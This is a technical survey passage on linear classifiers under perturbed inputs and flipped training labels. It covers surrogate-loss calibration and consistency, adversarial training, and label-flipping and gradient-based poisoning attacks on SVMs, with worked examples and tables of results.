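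The usual SVM penalises ½‖w‖² instead of ‖w‖, but the two forms give the same classifiers once the trade-off between penalty and loss is adjusted. Comparing their gradients gives c = ‖w‖/C. On non-separable data, an SVM trained with C = 1 that ends with ‖w‖ = 5 therefore minimises the worst-case hinge loss when the inputs can move a total Euclidean distance of c = 5. The penalty would be the sum of the absolute weights if the limit applied to changes in each coordinate instead.

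Xu and colleagues extend the result to kernel SVMs, where the perturbations act on the transformed features. *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi, 2013) gives a counterexample to the theorem that extended this protection to perturbations of the original inputs. Linear classifiers work on the original inputs, so the counterexample doesn't apply to them.

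### The weights that each loss selects

When the training data are separable, the log loss and the hinge loss can lead to the same boundary. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses gradient descent on the log loss without a penalty. The weights grow without limit, roughly as log t after t steps, but their direction converges to that of the hard-margin SVM, the classifier with the largest geometric margin.

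This happens because the slope of the log loss shrinks exponentially at large margins. An example at margin 10 affects the gradient about 22,000 times as much as one at margin 20. As the weights grow, only the examples closest to the boundary still affect the direction of w, and these examples determine the hard-margin SVM.

The hinge loss reaches the same direction if its norm penalty shrinks to zero. Without a penalty it may not, because its gradient vanishes once every margin exceeds 1. The two losses therefore agree in the limit of infinite training for the log loss and a vanishing penalty for the hinge loss. Convergence is also slow. The gap to the largest margin shrinks as 1/log t, so the gap left after a thousand steps halves only after about a million. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Savarese and colleagues, 2018) shows that more aggressive step sizes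 speed this up for the exponential loss, and that losses with heavier tails may not lead to the maximum margin.

Soudry and colleagues point out that treating the offset as the weight on a constant input makes training minimise ‖w‖² + b², which can give a different boundary from the SVM's. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam also change the direction that training converges to.

Maximising the Euclidean margin protects the training examples best only against Euclidean perturbations. Suppose there is one positive example at (3, 4) and one negative example at (−3, −4), and the classifier has no offset. The maximum-margin direction is (3, 4), which puts both examples at a Euclidean distance of 5 from the boundary, but changing each coordinate by 3.57 is enough to reach it. The direction (0, 1) reduces the Euclidean distance to 4 but raises the per-coordinate change needed to 4. Boosting with the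 exponential loss and small enough steps converges to the second kind of solution, which maximises the per-coordinate change needed to reach the boundary.

This agreement between the losses does not hold for every poisoned dataset. If flipped labels make the data non-separable, the log loss usually has a finite minimiser, and the two losses can again lead to different directions.

### What adversarial training changes

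Adversarial training finds the worst perturbation of each training input at every step and updates the weights on the perturbed inputs. Li and colleagues prove that when the perturbations have Euclidean norm at most e, with e smaller than the largest possible margin γ, adversarial training converges to the same direction as ordinary training, but faster. After T steps, its error in direction is of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training. Achieving this rate requires a good estimate of γ, because e must be set just below γ, with a gap that depends on T.

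Charles and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the log loss. Gradient descent on perturbed inputs guarantees a margin of e after a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − e), whereas ordinary gradient descent can take exponentially many. This result depends on the gradient updates. If each round instead uses an arbitrary linear separator of all the clean and perturbed examples so far, the number of rounds can be exponential in the number of features, even with two training examples.

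With other norms, adversarial training also changes the direction to which the classifier converges. Li and colleagues show that this direction has the largest Euclidean margin after the worst perturbation. For the two examples at (3, 4) and (−3, −4) and a per-coordinate limit e below 3, the direction is (3 − e, 4 − e). Training with e = 2 gives (1, 2), which withstands changes of up to 3.67 per coordinate, and training with e between 3 and 4 gives (0, 1). The theorem for general norms gives only logarithmic convergence, so the faster rate does not carry over.

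### One budget for moved inputs and flipped labels

*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) covers perturbed inputs and flipped labels in one model. The distance between two labelled examples is the distance between their inputs, plus κ if their labels differ. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one into the other. The method chooses w to minimise the highest average log loss over all distributions within Wasserstein distance ε of the training set.

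An adversary with ε = 0.02 and κ = 1 can flip 2% of the labels, move every input by 0.02, or flip 1% and move the inputs by 0.01 on average. The adversary can also split an example and change only part of its weight.

The minimisation over so many distributions reduces to a convex program. With no offset and zᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ), it is:

minimise λε + (1/n) Σ sᵢ over w, λ and s₁, …, sₙ, subject to

- log(1 + exp(−zᵢ)) ≤ sᵢ for every i
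- log(1 + exp(zᵢ)) − λκ ≤ sᵢ for every i
- D(w) ≤ λ

λ is the Lagrange multiplier on the adversary's budget. The first constraint bounds the loss under the recorded label, and the second bounds the loss under the flipped label minus λ times the budget used by the flip. The third ensures that moving an input raises the log loss by no more than λ per unit moved, because a move of one unit raises it by less than D(w).

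Since a flip adds zᵢ to the log loss, the objective also equals

λε + average log loss + (1/n) Σ max(0, zᵢ − λκ).

The last term penalises very confident predictions, because an adversary gains most by flipping the labels of those examples. As κ grows, the adversary no longer gains by flipping labels, and the program reduces to the average log loss plus ε·D(w). Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues thereby recover ordinary norm-penalised logistic regression as the case in which the labels are certainly correct. This equivalence also holds for separable data, unlike the one for the hinge loss, because the adversary can move a tiny share of an example's weight so far that the log loss rises at nearly its maximum rate.

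The program also gives a guarantee against poisoning. If an attacker flipped m of the n labels, the clean training set lies within κm/n of the corrupted one. If ε is at least κm/n, the program's optimal value is an upper bound on the average log loss of the trained w on the clean set.

A bound on the loss does not ensure a useful classifier, however. In the earlier example of ten examples on a line, with the flipped one at distance 12, the ordinary log loss rises to the right of w = 0. The robust objective is never below the log loss and equals it at w = 0, so the program cannot return the correct positive weight. With a budget for one flip, it returns w = 0, which makes no prediction.

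Choosing ε is also difficult. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a radius for which the ball contains the true distribution with high probability, but for a large sample size n, this radius shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. With 20 features, halving the radius takes about a million times as much data. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) studies this kind of robustness combined with robustness to perturbed inputs.

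### How fitting flipped labels raises robust error

Flipped training labels can make a classifier easier to attack at test time without reducing its clean accuracy. With enough features, a linear classifier can fit every label in the training set, including the wrong ones, by using larger weights.

Suppose 100 training examples share one useful feature, which is +1 or −1 according to the true class. Each example also has its own feature, which is 5 for that example and 0 for all the others. New inputs have the same form, but their own features did not appear in training. The distances below come from a direct calculation without an offset, and every classifier in the table classifies all new inputs correctly.

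| Distance from new inputs to the boundary | 0 flips | 1 flip | 10 flips | 40 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin classifier | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| SVM with a very strong penalty | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

The maximum-margin classifier fits a flipped label by putting a large weight on that example's own feature. This feature is zero in new inputs, so the weight does not affect their scores, but it makes w longer and so brings the boundary closer to them. With ten flips, a Euclidean perturbation of size 0.6 raises the error from 0% to 100%, while without flips it does not change the error.

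A bounded loss does not by itself prevent a classifier from fitting flipped labels. Weights that fit all 100 recorded labels with a margin of 1 have zero ramp loss, so minimising the loss does not favour ignoring the flipped labels unless a norm penalty outweighs the reduction in loss from fitting them. The very strong penalty in the table (λ ≥ 26) gives weights in the same direction as the unhinged loss, which cannot put extra weight on the flipped examples.

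Adversarial training helps only if its perturbations are large enough. After ten flips, the maximum-margin classifier separates the training examples with a margin of 0.72. Euclidean adversarial training with e below 0.72 converges to the same direction and still fits every flipped label. With a larger e, no linear classifier can fit all the recorded labels under attack. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect in neural networks. Robustly trained networks failed to fit some mislabelled training images. They also failed to fit some unusual images with correct labels, which partly explains their lower clean accuracy.

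In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) study linear regression with more parameters than examples. They prove that, under suitable conditions, no strength of the squared-norm penalty makes both the ordinary and the adversarial risk small.

Fitting flipped labels can also make nonlinear classifiers vulnerable to perturbed inputs. If a new input lies close to a mislabelled training example of the same true class, an attacker can move it onto that example, where the classifier gives the wrong label. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, this makes most inputs vulnerable if they fall into a modest number of small single-class clusters.

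*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) removes the single-class condition. Suppose N balls of radius ρ/2 cover all possible inputs and a share η of the labels flips at random. With at least (8N/η)·log(2N/δ) training examples, there is a probability of 1 − δ that every classifier that fits them all has a robust error of at least 25% against perturbations of size ρ.

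The required sample can be far larger than any real dataset. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Paleka and Sanyal estimate more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples at ρ = 0.2 per pixel, although experiments show the effect with 50,000. They also prove that a bound covering all data and all classifiers cannot be much better, because some classifiers can fit exponentially many noisy examples and stay robust. The harm seen in practice must therefore depend partly on which classifier training selects from the many that fit the data.

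In the 100-example dataset, if each class contains a flipped example, every classifier that fits all the labels is vulnerable to perturbations of about 7.07, the distance from a new input to a training example of its class. With ten flipped labels, the maximum-margin linear classifier fails at a perturbation of 0.46. A linear classifier has to move its whole boundary to fit a wrong label, whereas a flexible classifier could confine each wrong label to a small region around one example.

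In this setting, an adversary who chooses which labels to flip may do little more harm than random flips. Paleka and Sanyal prove that, for classifiers that fit every training label, random flips guarantee nearly as much robust error as the worst choice of the same number of flips, given slightly more data and a slightly larger perturbation. In their experiments, mistakes by human annotators did less harm than random flips at the same rate.

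## Proofs about which losses aim at the right target under perturbed inputs

Adversarial training minimises a surrogate loss on perturbed inputs, but the aim is low robust error. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the classifier with the lowest loss may not have the lowest robust error. For ordinary error and unrestricted classifiers, a convex loss avoids this problem if it has a negative slope at margin zero, as the hinge and log losses do. This condition is not enough when inputs are perturbed.

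### Calibration, one input at a time

Take a single input x that has label +1 with probability p and label −1 otherwise. If the classifier gives it the score s, its expected loss is

pℓ(s) + (1 − p)ℓ(−s).

A loss is calibrated for robust error if, for every x and p, any score that brings this expected loss close enough to its minimum also brings the expected robust error at x close to its own minimum.

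*Corrigendum to: Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020), the corrected version of the original paper, studies linear classifiers with ‖w‖ = 1, no offset and inputs of length at most 1. The score is then the signed distance to the boundary. By the dual-norm formula, a Euclidean perturbation of size e can produce an error exactly when the score margin z is at most e. Robust error is therefore the 0-1 loss with its jump moved from 0 to e, which holds only because ‖w‖ is fixed at 1.

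### Why convex losses fail

The problem arises at inputs whose labels are evenly split (p = ½). There, a score farther than e from zero gives an expected robust error of ½, because the attacker cannot change its sign and the classifier is right for one of the two labels. A score within e of zero gives an expected robust error of 1, because the attacker can push it to the wrong side of zero for either label.

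At p = ½, the expected value of a convex loss ℓ is the average of ℓ(s) and ℓ(−s), which is never below ℓ(0). The expected loss is therefore minimized at s = 0, the worst of these scores. Bao and colleagues conclude that no convex loss is calibrated for robust error with linear classifiers unless the distribution is restricted.

In the table below, a loss "shifted by 0.5" is ℓ(z − 0.5), so the margin must be 0.5 larger to give the same loss. The example assumes e < 2 and an input long enough to reach a score of 2.

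| Expected value at p = ½ | Score 0 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust error | 1 | 0.5 |
| Log loss | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Log loss shifted by 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.39 |
| Hinge loss | 1 | 1.5 |
| Ramp loss | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp loss shifted by 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Shifting the log loss doesn't help, because the shifted loss is still convex. Adversarial training with a convex loss doesn't help either, because at fixed norm it amounts to shifting the loss by e. The plain ramp loss has the same value at both scores, so minimising it doesn't push the score away from the boundary. Only the shifted ramp loss is lower at the score with the lower robust error.

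### Which bounded losses are calibrated

Bao and colleagues give an exact condition for losses that are bounded, continuous and never increase with the margin. They also assume that ℓ(−s) exceeds ℓ(s) for scores between e and 1, and that the expected loss never dips between two higher values. Such a loss is calibrated for robust error if and only if

ℓ(e) + ℓ(−e) > ℓ(s) + ℓ(−s)

for every s above e, up to the largest possible score of 1. A symmetric loss fails because the two sides are equal.

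The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(z)), satisfies the condition after any positive shift. The ramp loss satisfies it only if the shift is between 1 − e and 1 + e. With a smaller shift β, the sum ℓ(s) + ℓ(−s) is constant for scores up to 1 − β, and a short input may be unable to score higher. For example, if e = 0.1 and β = 0.5, an input of length 0.4 has the same expected loss at every score it can reach.

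Some bounded losses need no shift. Bao and colleagues give the example of the squared hinge loss capped at 1. The ramp loss with ceiling 1 also satisfies the condition, unlike the symmetric version with ceiling 2.

### Resisting flips and aiming at robust error

Symmetric losses resist random label flips because ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant. Calibration for robust error requires this sum to be larger near the boundary than farther out, so no loss is both symmetric and calibrated. Adversarial training with the sigmoid loss at fixed norm shifts the loss by e, which makes it calibrated but no longer symmetric.

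To see what this does to training, write the expected loss of an example under random flips at rate η as

(1 − 2η)ℓ(z) + η(ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)).

The second term is the same for both labels. With a convex loss, it rises or stays the same as an example moves away from the boundary on either side. This is how the large-margin example leads training to a bad classifier in Long and Servedio's construction. With a shifted ramp or sigmoid loss, the term is largest near the boundary, so flipping labels pushes training towards a boundary that runs through an empty region, even if that boundary puts more inputs on the wrong side.

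Robust error itself has this property, since the corresponding sum is 2 for margins within e of zero and 1 elsewhere. Even a perfect search for the lowest robust error on flipped labels can therefore choose the wrong classifier. Suppose that, on clean labels, classifier A makes no ordinary errors but has 10% of inputs within the attacker's reach. Classifier B has no inputs within reach but misclassifies 15%. After 30% random flips, a direct calculation gives:

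| Robust error | Clean labels | 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 10% | 37% |
| Classifier B | 15% | 36% |

This reversal cannot happen if A has zero robust error on clean labels, because its robust error after the flips is then η, and no classifier can do better. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Srebro, 2020) shows that in this setting, robust linear classifiers can be learned efficiently under random flips for perturbations in any ℓp norm, including Euclidean and per-coordinate limits.

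### Simulations

Bao and colleagues tested the theory on two two-dimensional synthetic datasets. One has two Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred at (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3). The other has slightly wider clouds, and the positive examples in a strip next to the boundary have their labels flipped to negative. They trained on 500 examples and rescaled the weights to norm 1 after every step.

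On the data with the flipped strip, the ramp and sigmoid losses approached the lowest possible robust error, while the hinge and log losses did not. In an illustration with e = 0.1, the best classifier under the shifted ramp loss left 1.2% of examples within the attacker's reach, compared with 10.4% for the shifted hinge loss. The hinge classifier made fewer ordinary errors.

On the unflipped clouds, the hinge loss came close to the lowest robust error but the log loss did not. Bao and colleagues take the log loss's failure as agreeing with their theorem, but the training procedure or the finite sample is a more likely cause. The two clouds are mirror images, so the diagonal boundary that minimises robust error also minimises both convex losses at norm 1.

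They also trained classifiers to tell the digit 0 from each of the other digits in MNIST, with e = 0.1 and a shift of 0.5. Averaged over the nine pairs, the robust error was 10.3% for the ramp loss, 11.4% for the hinge loss, 13.0% for the sigmoid loss and 28.6% for the log loss. These results don't follow the theory closely. A shift of 0.5 is too small for the ramp loss to be calibrated at e = 0.1, yet it had the lowest average error. The sigmoid loss is calibrated, but the hinge loss had a lower error on seven of the nine pairs.

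### From one input to a whole distribution

Calibration is defined separately for each input, but a linear classifier's scores cannot be set independently of one another. A loss is consistent if the robust error approaches its minimum whenever the average loss over the whole distribution approaches its own minimum. The original version of Bao and colleagues' paper stated that calibration implies consistency. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) showed that it does not, and the corrected version of Bao and colleagues' paper omits the claim.

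Awasthi and colleagues prove that no continuous loss of the score margin, nor the worst-case version of any such loss, is consistent for linear classifiers on every distribution. Their example uses inputs spread evenly around the unit circle and e = 0.71. Labels are positive on the right half, negative in the lower left quarter, and 75% negative in the upper left quarter.

The best robust classifier has w at 45 degrees to the horizontal axis and a robust error of 50%. The hinge, log, ramp and sigmoid losses all put w at about 8 degrees, and the robust error, reported for three of them, is about 52.6%. Calibrated and uncalibrated losses therefore miss the target by about the same amount. The target is strange, though, because by direct calculation the best robust classifier gets 25% of unperturbed inputs wrong, while the classifiers these losses produce get only about 9.5% wrong.

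Minimizing a loss can give a boundary with robust errors even when the distribution allows zero robust error. In another experiment, the positive examples lie on a vertical segment at x₁ = 0.109 and the negative ones on a segment at x₁ = −0.109, with one segment above the horizontal axis and the other below it. With e = 0.1, a vertical boundary has no robust errors. But a tilted boundary gives much higher scores to examples far from the horizontal axis, and minimizing any of the four losses gives a tilted boundary, with robust errors of 7% to 8%. Minimizing a steeper ramp loss, which is already zero at a score of 0.109, gives the vertical boundary.

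Awasthi and colleagues prove that a calibrated loss is consistent if some classifier in the model class has zero robust error and some classifier in the class reaches the lowest average loss any function could achieve. The steeper ramp loss meets both conditions on the two segments, while the four standard losses fail the second. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Bao and colleagues' ramp and sigmoid losses approached the lowest robust error on their synthetic data, where the conditions do not hold.

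### Without the restriction to linear models

In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) allow the classifier to be any function and use worst-case losses. Minimizing a convex loss or a plain symmetric loss still does not guarantee the lowest error under attack. At an input with evenly split labels, a function can take tiny positive and negative values within the attacker's reach. Its loss is then almost ℓ(0) on both labels, which is close to the minimum average loss, but the attacker can always produce an error.

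In their analysis, shifted odd losses are calibrated at every perturbation size. Such a loss is a symmetric loss that decreases through margin zero, moved to the right by any positive amount. The ramp loss no longer needs a large shift, because an unrestricted function can give even a short input a high score.

Meunier and colleagues also object that the 0-1 loss in the earlier papers counts a score of exactly zero as wrong for both labels. Under that convention, convex losses fail even without an attacker, because they allow a score of zero on an input with evenly split labels. The objection is fair, but convex losses still fail when the classifier is linear and e is positive, because the attacker can push any score near zero to either side, whatever the convention for zero.

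They left open whether shifted odd losses are consistent as well as calibrated. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, gives an exact condition from related work. A loss is consistent on every distribution if and only if its lowest expected value at p = ½ is below ℓ(0). The ramp loss shifted by 0.5 meets this condition, because its lowest expected value at p = ½ is 1 and ℓ(0) is 1.5. This guarantee applies to unrestricted functions, but Awasthi and colleagues' theorem rules it out for linear classifiers with any continuous loss.

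### When convex losses are safe

These calibration failures all involve inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely, so one remedy is to assume that there are no such inputs. Bao and colleagues prove that if |2p − 1| is at least some ξ > 0 at every input, the hinge loss is calibrated for linear classifiers of norm 1. The scores of these classifiers lie between −1 and 1, so the hinge loss never reaches its flat part. Its expected value is therefore linear in s and decreases towards the more likely label unless p is ½.

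For the log loss, ξ must exceed tanh(e/2), because the expected loss is lowest at a score of ln(p/(1 − p)), which must exceed e. For e = 0.1, p must be below 47.5% or above 52.5%. Longer weight vectors make the requirement stricter. At ‖w‖ = 10, the score must exceed 1, so p must be below 27% or above 73%.

For unrestricted classifiers, Frank (2024) replaces the noise condition with an exact criterion. If the inputs have a density, a convex loss is consistent if and only if the optimal robust classifier is unique up to equivalence. Two optimal classifiers are equivalent if every way of labelling the inputs on which they disagree also gives an optimal classifier.

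For two equally likely Gaussian classes on a line with the same variance, the best robust classifier is essentially unique when e is less than half the distance between the means. For larger e, the best choices are to predict +1 everywhere or −1 everywhere, each with a robust error of 50%. Here the guarantee for convex losses fails only when no classifier can beat a constant prediction under attack. This does not hold for every distribution. Frank cites one whose best ordinary classifier is unique but whose best robust classifier is not unique for any positive e. It is an open question which well-behaved distributions avoid this.

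*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) shows that noise must be low after the attack. Suppose every positive example is at 1, every negative example is at −1, and an attacker can move each input by up to e = 1. The original labels have no noise, but the attacker can move every input to 0, where the two classes are evenly split. A low-noise condition on the original data, like Bao and colleagues', therefore cannot guarantee consistency.

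If p stays at least α away from ½ under an optimal attack, Frank's theorem bounds the excess robust error by a multiple of the excess worst-case loss. Both excesses are measured from the best any function can achieve. The multiple is 2.62 divided by the gap between ℓ(0) and the lowest expected loss at p = ½ − α. Its values for the losses here are as follows.

| Multiple in the bound | α = 0.25 | α = 0.05 | α = 0 |
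|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | 5.2 | 26 | no bound |
| Log loss | 20 | about 520 | no bound |
| Ramp loss shifted by 0.5 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

The log loss does poorly because its lowest expected value barely changes as p moves away from ½. All the multiples may be larger than necessary, since Frank does not settle whether the bounds are the best possible. The bounds also apply to linear classifiers, but are useful only if a linear classifier can bring the worst-case loss close to the minimum over all functions.

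If zero robust error is achievable, the bound follows because every example on which an attack can succeed has a worst-case loss of at least ℓ(0). The robust error is therefore at most the average worst-case loss divided by ℓ(0).

In the two-segments experiment, the hinge loss failed when ‖w‖ was held at 1 and training left out the attack. This bound suggests that those two choices, not convexity, caused the failure. If the norm can grow to about 111, the vertical boundary has a worst-case hinge loss of zero, and any linear classifier with zero worst-case hinge loss has zero robust error.

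### Adversarial training with flipped labels

Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, study flipped labels and perturbed inputs together. An adversary may corrupt the training labels in any way, and the target is opt, the lowest robust error of any linear classifier on the corrupted distribution. The results require that the inputs not concentrate too heavily near any boundary, which holds for Gaussian inputs with equal variance in all directions.

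Adversarial training against Euclidean perturbations reaches a robust error of order √opt with the log loss (ignoring logarithmic factors) and of order opt with a non-convex sigmoidal loss.

The square root comes, roughly, from balancing two contributions to the log loss. Examples that the best classifier gets wrong contribute about opt·‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, and correctly classified examples just outside the attacker's reach contribute about 1/‖w‖. The total is smallest when ‖w‖ is about 1/√opt, which makes each contribution about √opt. With a bounded loss, the misclassified examples contribute at most a constant times opt, however long w is.

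A better proof probably could not remove the square root. With no perturbation, robust error is the same as ordinary error, and in Ji and colleagues' construction the log-loss minimiser already has an error of order √opt.

With per-coordinate perturbations, the guarantees weaken as the number of features d grows. The bound is of order d^(1/4)·√opt + d^(1/2)·opt for the log loss and at worst of order d^(1/4)·opt for the sigmoidal loss. With 10,000 features and opt = 0.01%, the bounds are about 11% for the log loss and 0.1% for the sigmoidal loss, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

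Zou and colleagues' guarantees are compatible with the theorem that no continuous loss is consistent for linear classifiers. The guarantees hold only for restricted input distributions and allow the robust error to exceed opt by a constant factor, whereas consistency requires the error to reach the minimum exactly.

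## Attack experiments on linear classifiers

The theorems so far cover the worst-case attacker, usually under conditions that real data may not meet. An experiment measures the error under one attack on one dataset. The result is only a lower bound on the possible harm, because a better attack might do more. A low error rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the loss is robust or the attack was weak.

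### Choosing which labels to flip

Trying every possible set of label flips takes too much computation, so attackers use heuristics. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020) describe five in *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* and credit them to Xiao and co-authors. The attacker knows the training data and the SVM's settings and can flip a fixed number of labels.

- *Alfa* searches for the labels that make the biggest difference between the losses of the classifiers trained on flipped and on original labels.
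- *Alfa-tilt* looks for the flips that tilt the boundary most, as a stand-in for error.
- *Farthest-first* flips the examples farthest from the clean SVM's boundary.
- *Nearest-first* flips the examples closest to it.
- *Random* picks examples blindly.

The choice of attack can matter a great deal. Take Long and Servedio's four-example dataset again, with g = 0.04 and no penalty. A direct calculation gives the share of all labels that an attacker must flip before the hinge loss misclassifies the penalizers:

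| Labels flipped | Hinge loss fails above |
|---|---|
| Only the large-margin example (far from the boundary) | 2.4% |
| Random | 8.05% |
| Only the penalizers (close to the boundary) | 25% |

An experimenter who flipped only the penalizers' labels would credit the hinge loss with ten times its real tolerance.

The ramp loss, at its global minimum, is vulnerable to different label flips than the hinge loss. Flipping labels on the large-margin example has no effect until every copy is mislabeled, which takes 25% of all labels. But if the attacker flips just over 12.5% of all labels, all on the puller, the classifier gets the puller wrong. The ramp loss is more robust than the hinge loss on this dataset, but a test that used only the attack that works best against the hinge loss would exaggerate the difference.

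Weerasinghe and colleagues also mention a "label noise robust" SVM, which assumes that every label flips with the same probability and builds this assumption into the matrix of similarities between training examples, so that more examples contribute to w. If this means averaging the matrix over all possible flips, then by direct calculation it mainly rounds off the kink in the hinge loss. The rounded loss keeps its full slope on badly misclassified examples, so it offers no special protection against flips far from the boundary.

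### Placing poison points by gradient

An attacker who can add examples has more freedom, because the inputs can move too. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, build a poison point in four steps:

1. Copy a training example from the class under attack and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the SVM on the clean data plus this point.
3. Calculate how the hinge loss on a separate validation set would change if the point moved, and move it a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
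4. Retrain, and repeat until the validation loss stops rising.

The calculation in step 3 relies on the SVM's solution changing smoothly as the point moves. This holds only while every training example keeps its status (beyond the margin, exactly on it, or violating it), so the attacker takes small steps and retrains the SVM after each one.

For a linear SVM, the validation loss has no upper limit, because a poison point x can contribute a vector of length up to C‖x‖ to w. The attacker therefore has to confine the point to a box. In a test on two Gaussian clouds, the poison point ended in a corner of the box.

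In the best-known experiment, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov trained linear SVMs with C = 1 on 100 MNIST images to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. In the runs they show, a single poison point raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack starts from an ordinary flipped label, so the same runs also show the effect of a random flip, which raised the error far less than the optimised point. During optimisation, the foot of the 7 straightened, making the digit look more like a 1, which was its flipped label.

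These runs were favourable because each shows the best of five starting points, as Biggio and colleagues explain in their 2014 study. When they averaged over many runs without restarts, the attacker needed at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same error, and the results varied widely between runs. They also point out that the attacker may not control the labels. For example, a spammer can send any message, but the filter's users decide whether to label it spam.

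### The hinge loss and the log loss under the same attacks

All of those digit experiments used the hinge loss. Suya and colleagues compare it with the log loss, using four attacks on seven datasets. One attack follows gradients, much like those above. The other three start from a target classifier, which is a bad classifier the attacker wants training to produce, and search for poison points that push training toward it. They made targets with error rates from 5% to 70% by flipping labels, and kept whichever attack did the most harm. All four attacks inject new points, so the results do not show what an attacker could do by flipping labels alone.

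The table gives the error before and after the attacker adds 3% poison, with the rise in percentage points. (Adult is census data, Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, and Enron contains emails. Filtered Enron leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the boundary.)

| Dataset | Hinge loss (SVM) | Rise | Log loss | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% → 3.0% | 2.7 | 0.6% → 2.9% | 2.3 |
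| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% → 3.6% | 2.4 | 2.2% → 4.0% | 1.8 |
| Adult | 21.5% → 24.7% | 3.2 | 20.1% → 22.6% | 2.5 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% → 10.9% | 6.6 | 5.1% → 10.9% | 5.8 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% → 8.7% | 7.9 | 1.7% → 8.5% | 6.8 |
| Enron | 2.9% → 34.8% | 31.9 | 2.5% → 35.6% | 33.1 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% → 33.3% | 33.1 | 0.3% → 33.3% | 33.0 |

The rise in error under attack differs by at most 1.2 points between losses, but by about 30 points between datasets. The log loss has the smaller rise on six of the seven datasets. This is a weak argument for using it, because on five of those six its error starts higher than the SVM's and ends within half a point of it.

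The gradient calculation for a single flipped label may explain why the two losses give such similar results. The most harmful poison points tend to lie at the edge of the feasible set with the wrong label, where the classifier strongly predicts the opposite label. The gradients of such points with respect to w are almost equally large under either loss.

Suya and colleagues did not compare the hinge and log losses under exactly the same conditions. They set the norm penalty λ to 0.01 for the log loss on Enron and to 0.09 everywhere else. The limit on how far poison can move w is proportional to 1/λ, so the log-loss classifier's limit was about nine times looser on Enron, the one dataset where it did worse. Even the same λ constrains the two classifiers slightly differently. At λ = 0.09, comparison with the all-zero classifier shows that ‖w‖ can be at most 4.7 under the hinge loss and 3.9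 under the log loss. Suya and colleagues say that their conclusions are insensitive to λ, which is plausible for the 30-point gaps between datasets but less certain for a one-point gap.

The penalty also makes studies harder to compare. In an SVM, the coefficients of all the poison points add up to at most ε/λ, where ε is the poisoning ratio. This limit is about one third for the 3% of poison here, but the single poison point in the 2012 digit experiment could have a coefficient of 1. This may partly explain why that one point did more harm than hundreds do to MNIST 1–7 here, although the tiny training set and the choice of the best run in that experiment must also have contributed.

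The attacker in these experiments sees the test set, and Dogfish has few examples and many features, so the attack can tailor its poison to the particular test images. The SVM's error reached 31.8% on the test images alone, compared with 6.5% on the clean training images. Suya and colleagues decided that neither figure reflected the error on new data, so they reported the error over both sets together.

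### Attack strength

Nobody knows how close these attacks come to the worst possible attack. On Enron, several of them did less harm when they added more poisoned data. Suya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an attacker can always do at least as well by using the full budget, so those attacks were not optimal.

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, compare attacks on linear SVMs more closely. Their attacker tries to make the classifier misclassify at least half of one chosen group, using as few poison points as possible. They describe random label flipping as relatively weak and warn that gradient attacks can get stuck in poor local optima, so they ran a target-based attack. They then reran it with the classifiers it had produced as new targets, and tried to beat both results with the KKT attack, another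 target-based method.

The second round gave the smallest attack in 3,736 of 12,317 cases on synthetic data, but in only 3 of 2,736 on Adult. The KKT attack was never the smallest on either dataset. Using it alone would have made every group look at least as hard to attack as it really was, and the error rates would not have revealed any overestimate.

### Why some datasets are easier to poison

Suya and colleagues explain the differences between datasets by projecting the data onto the clean classifier's weight vector, which gives each input a single number. They then measure three things:

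- *separability*: the distance between the two classes' average projections
- *spread*: the standard deviation of the projections within a class
- *size*: the distance between the lowest and highest projections that the feasible set allows

Dividing separability by spread and by size gives two ratios that do not depend on the length of w. Datasets with higher ratios should be harder to poison.

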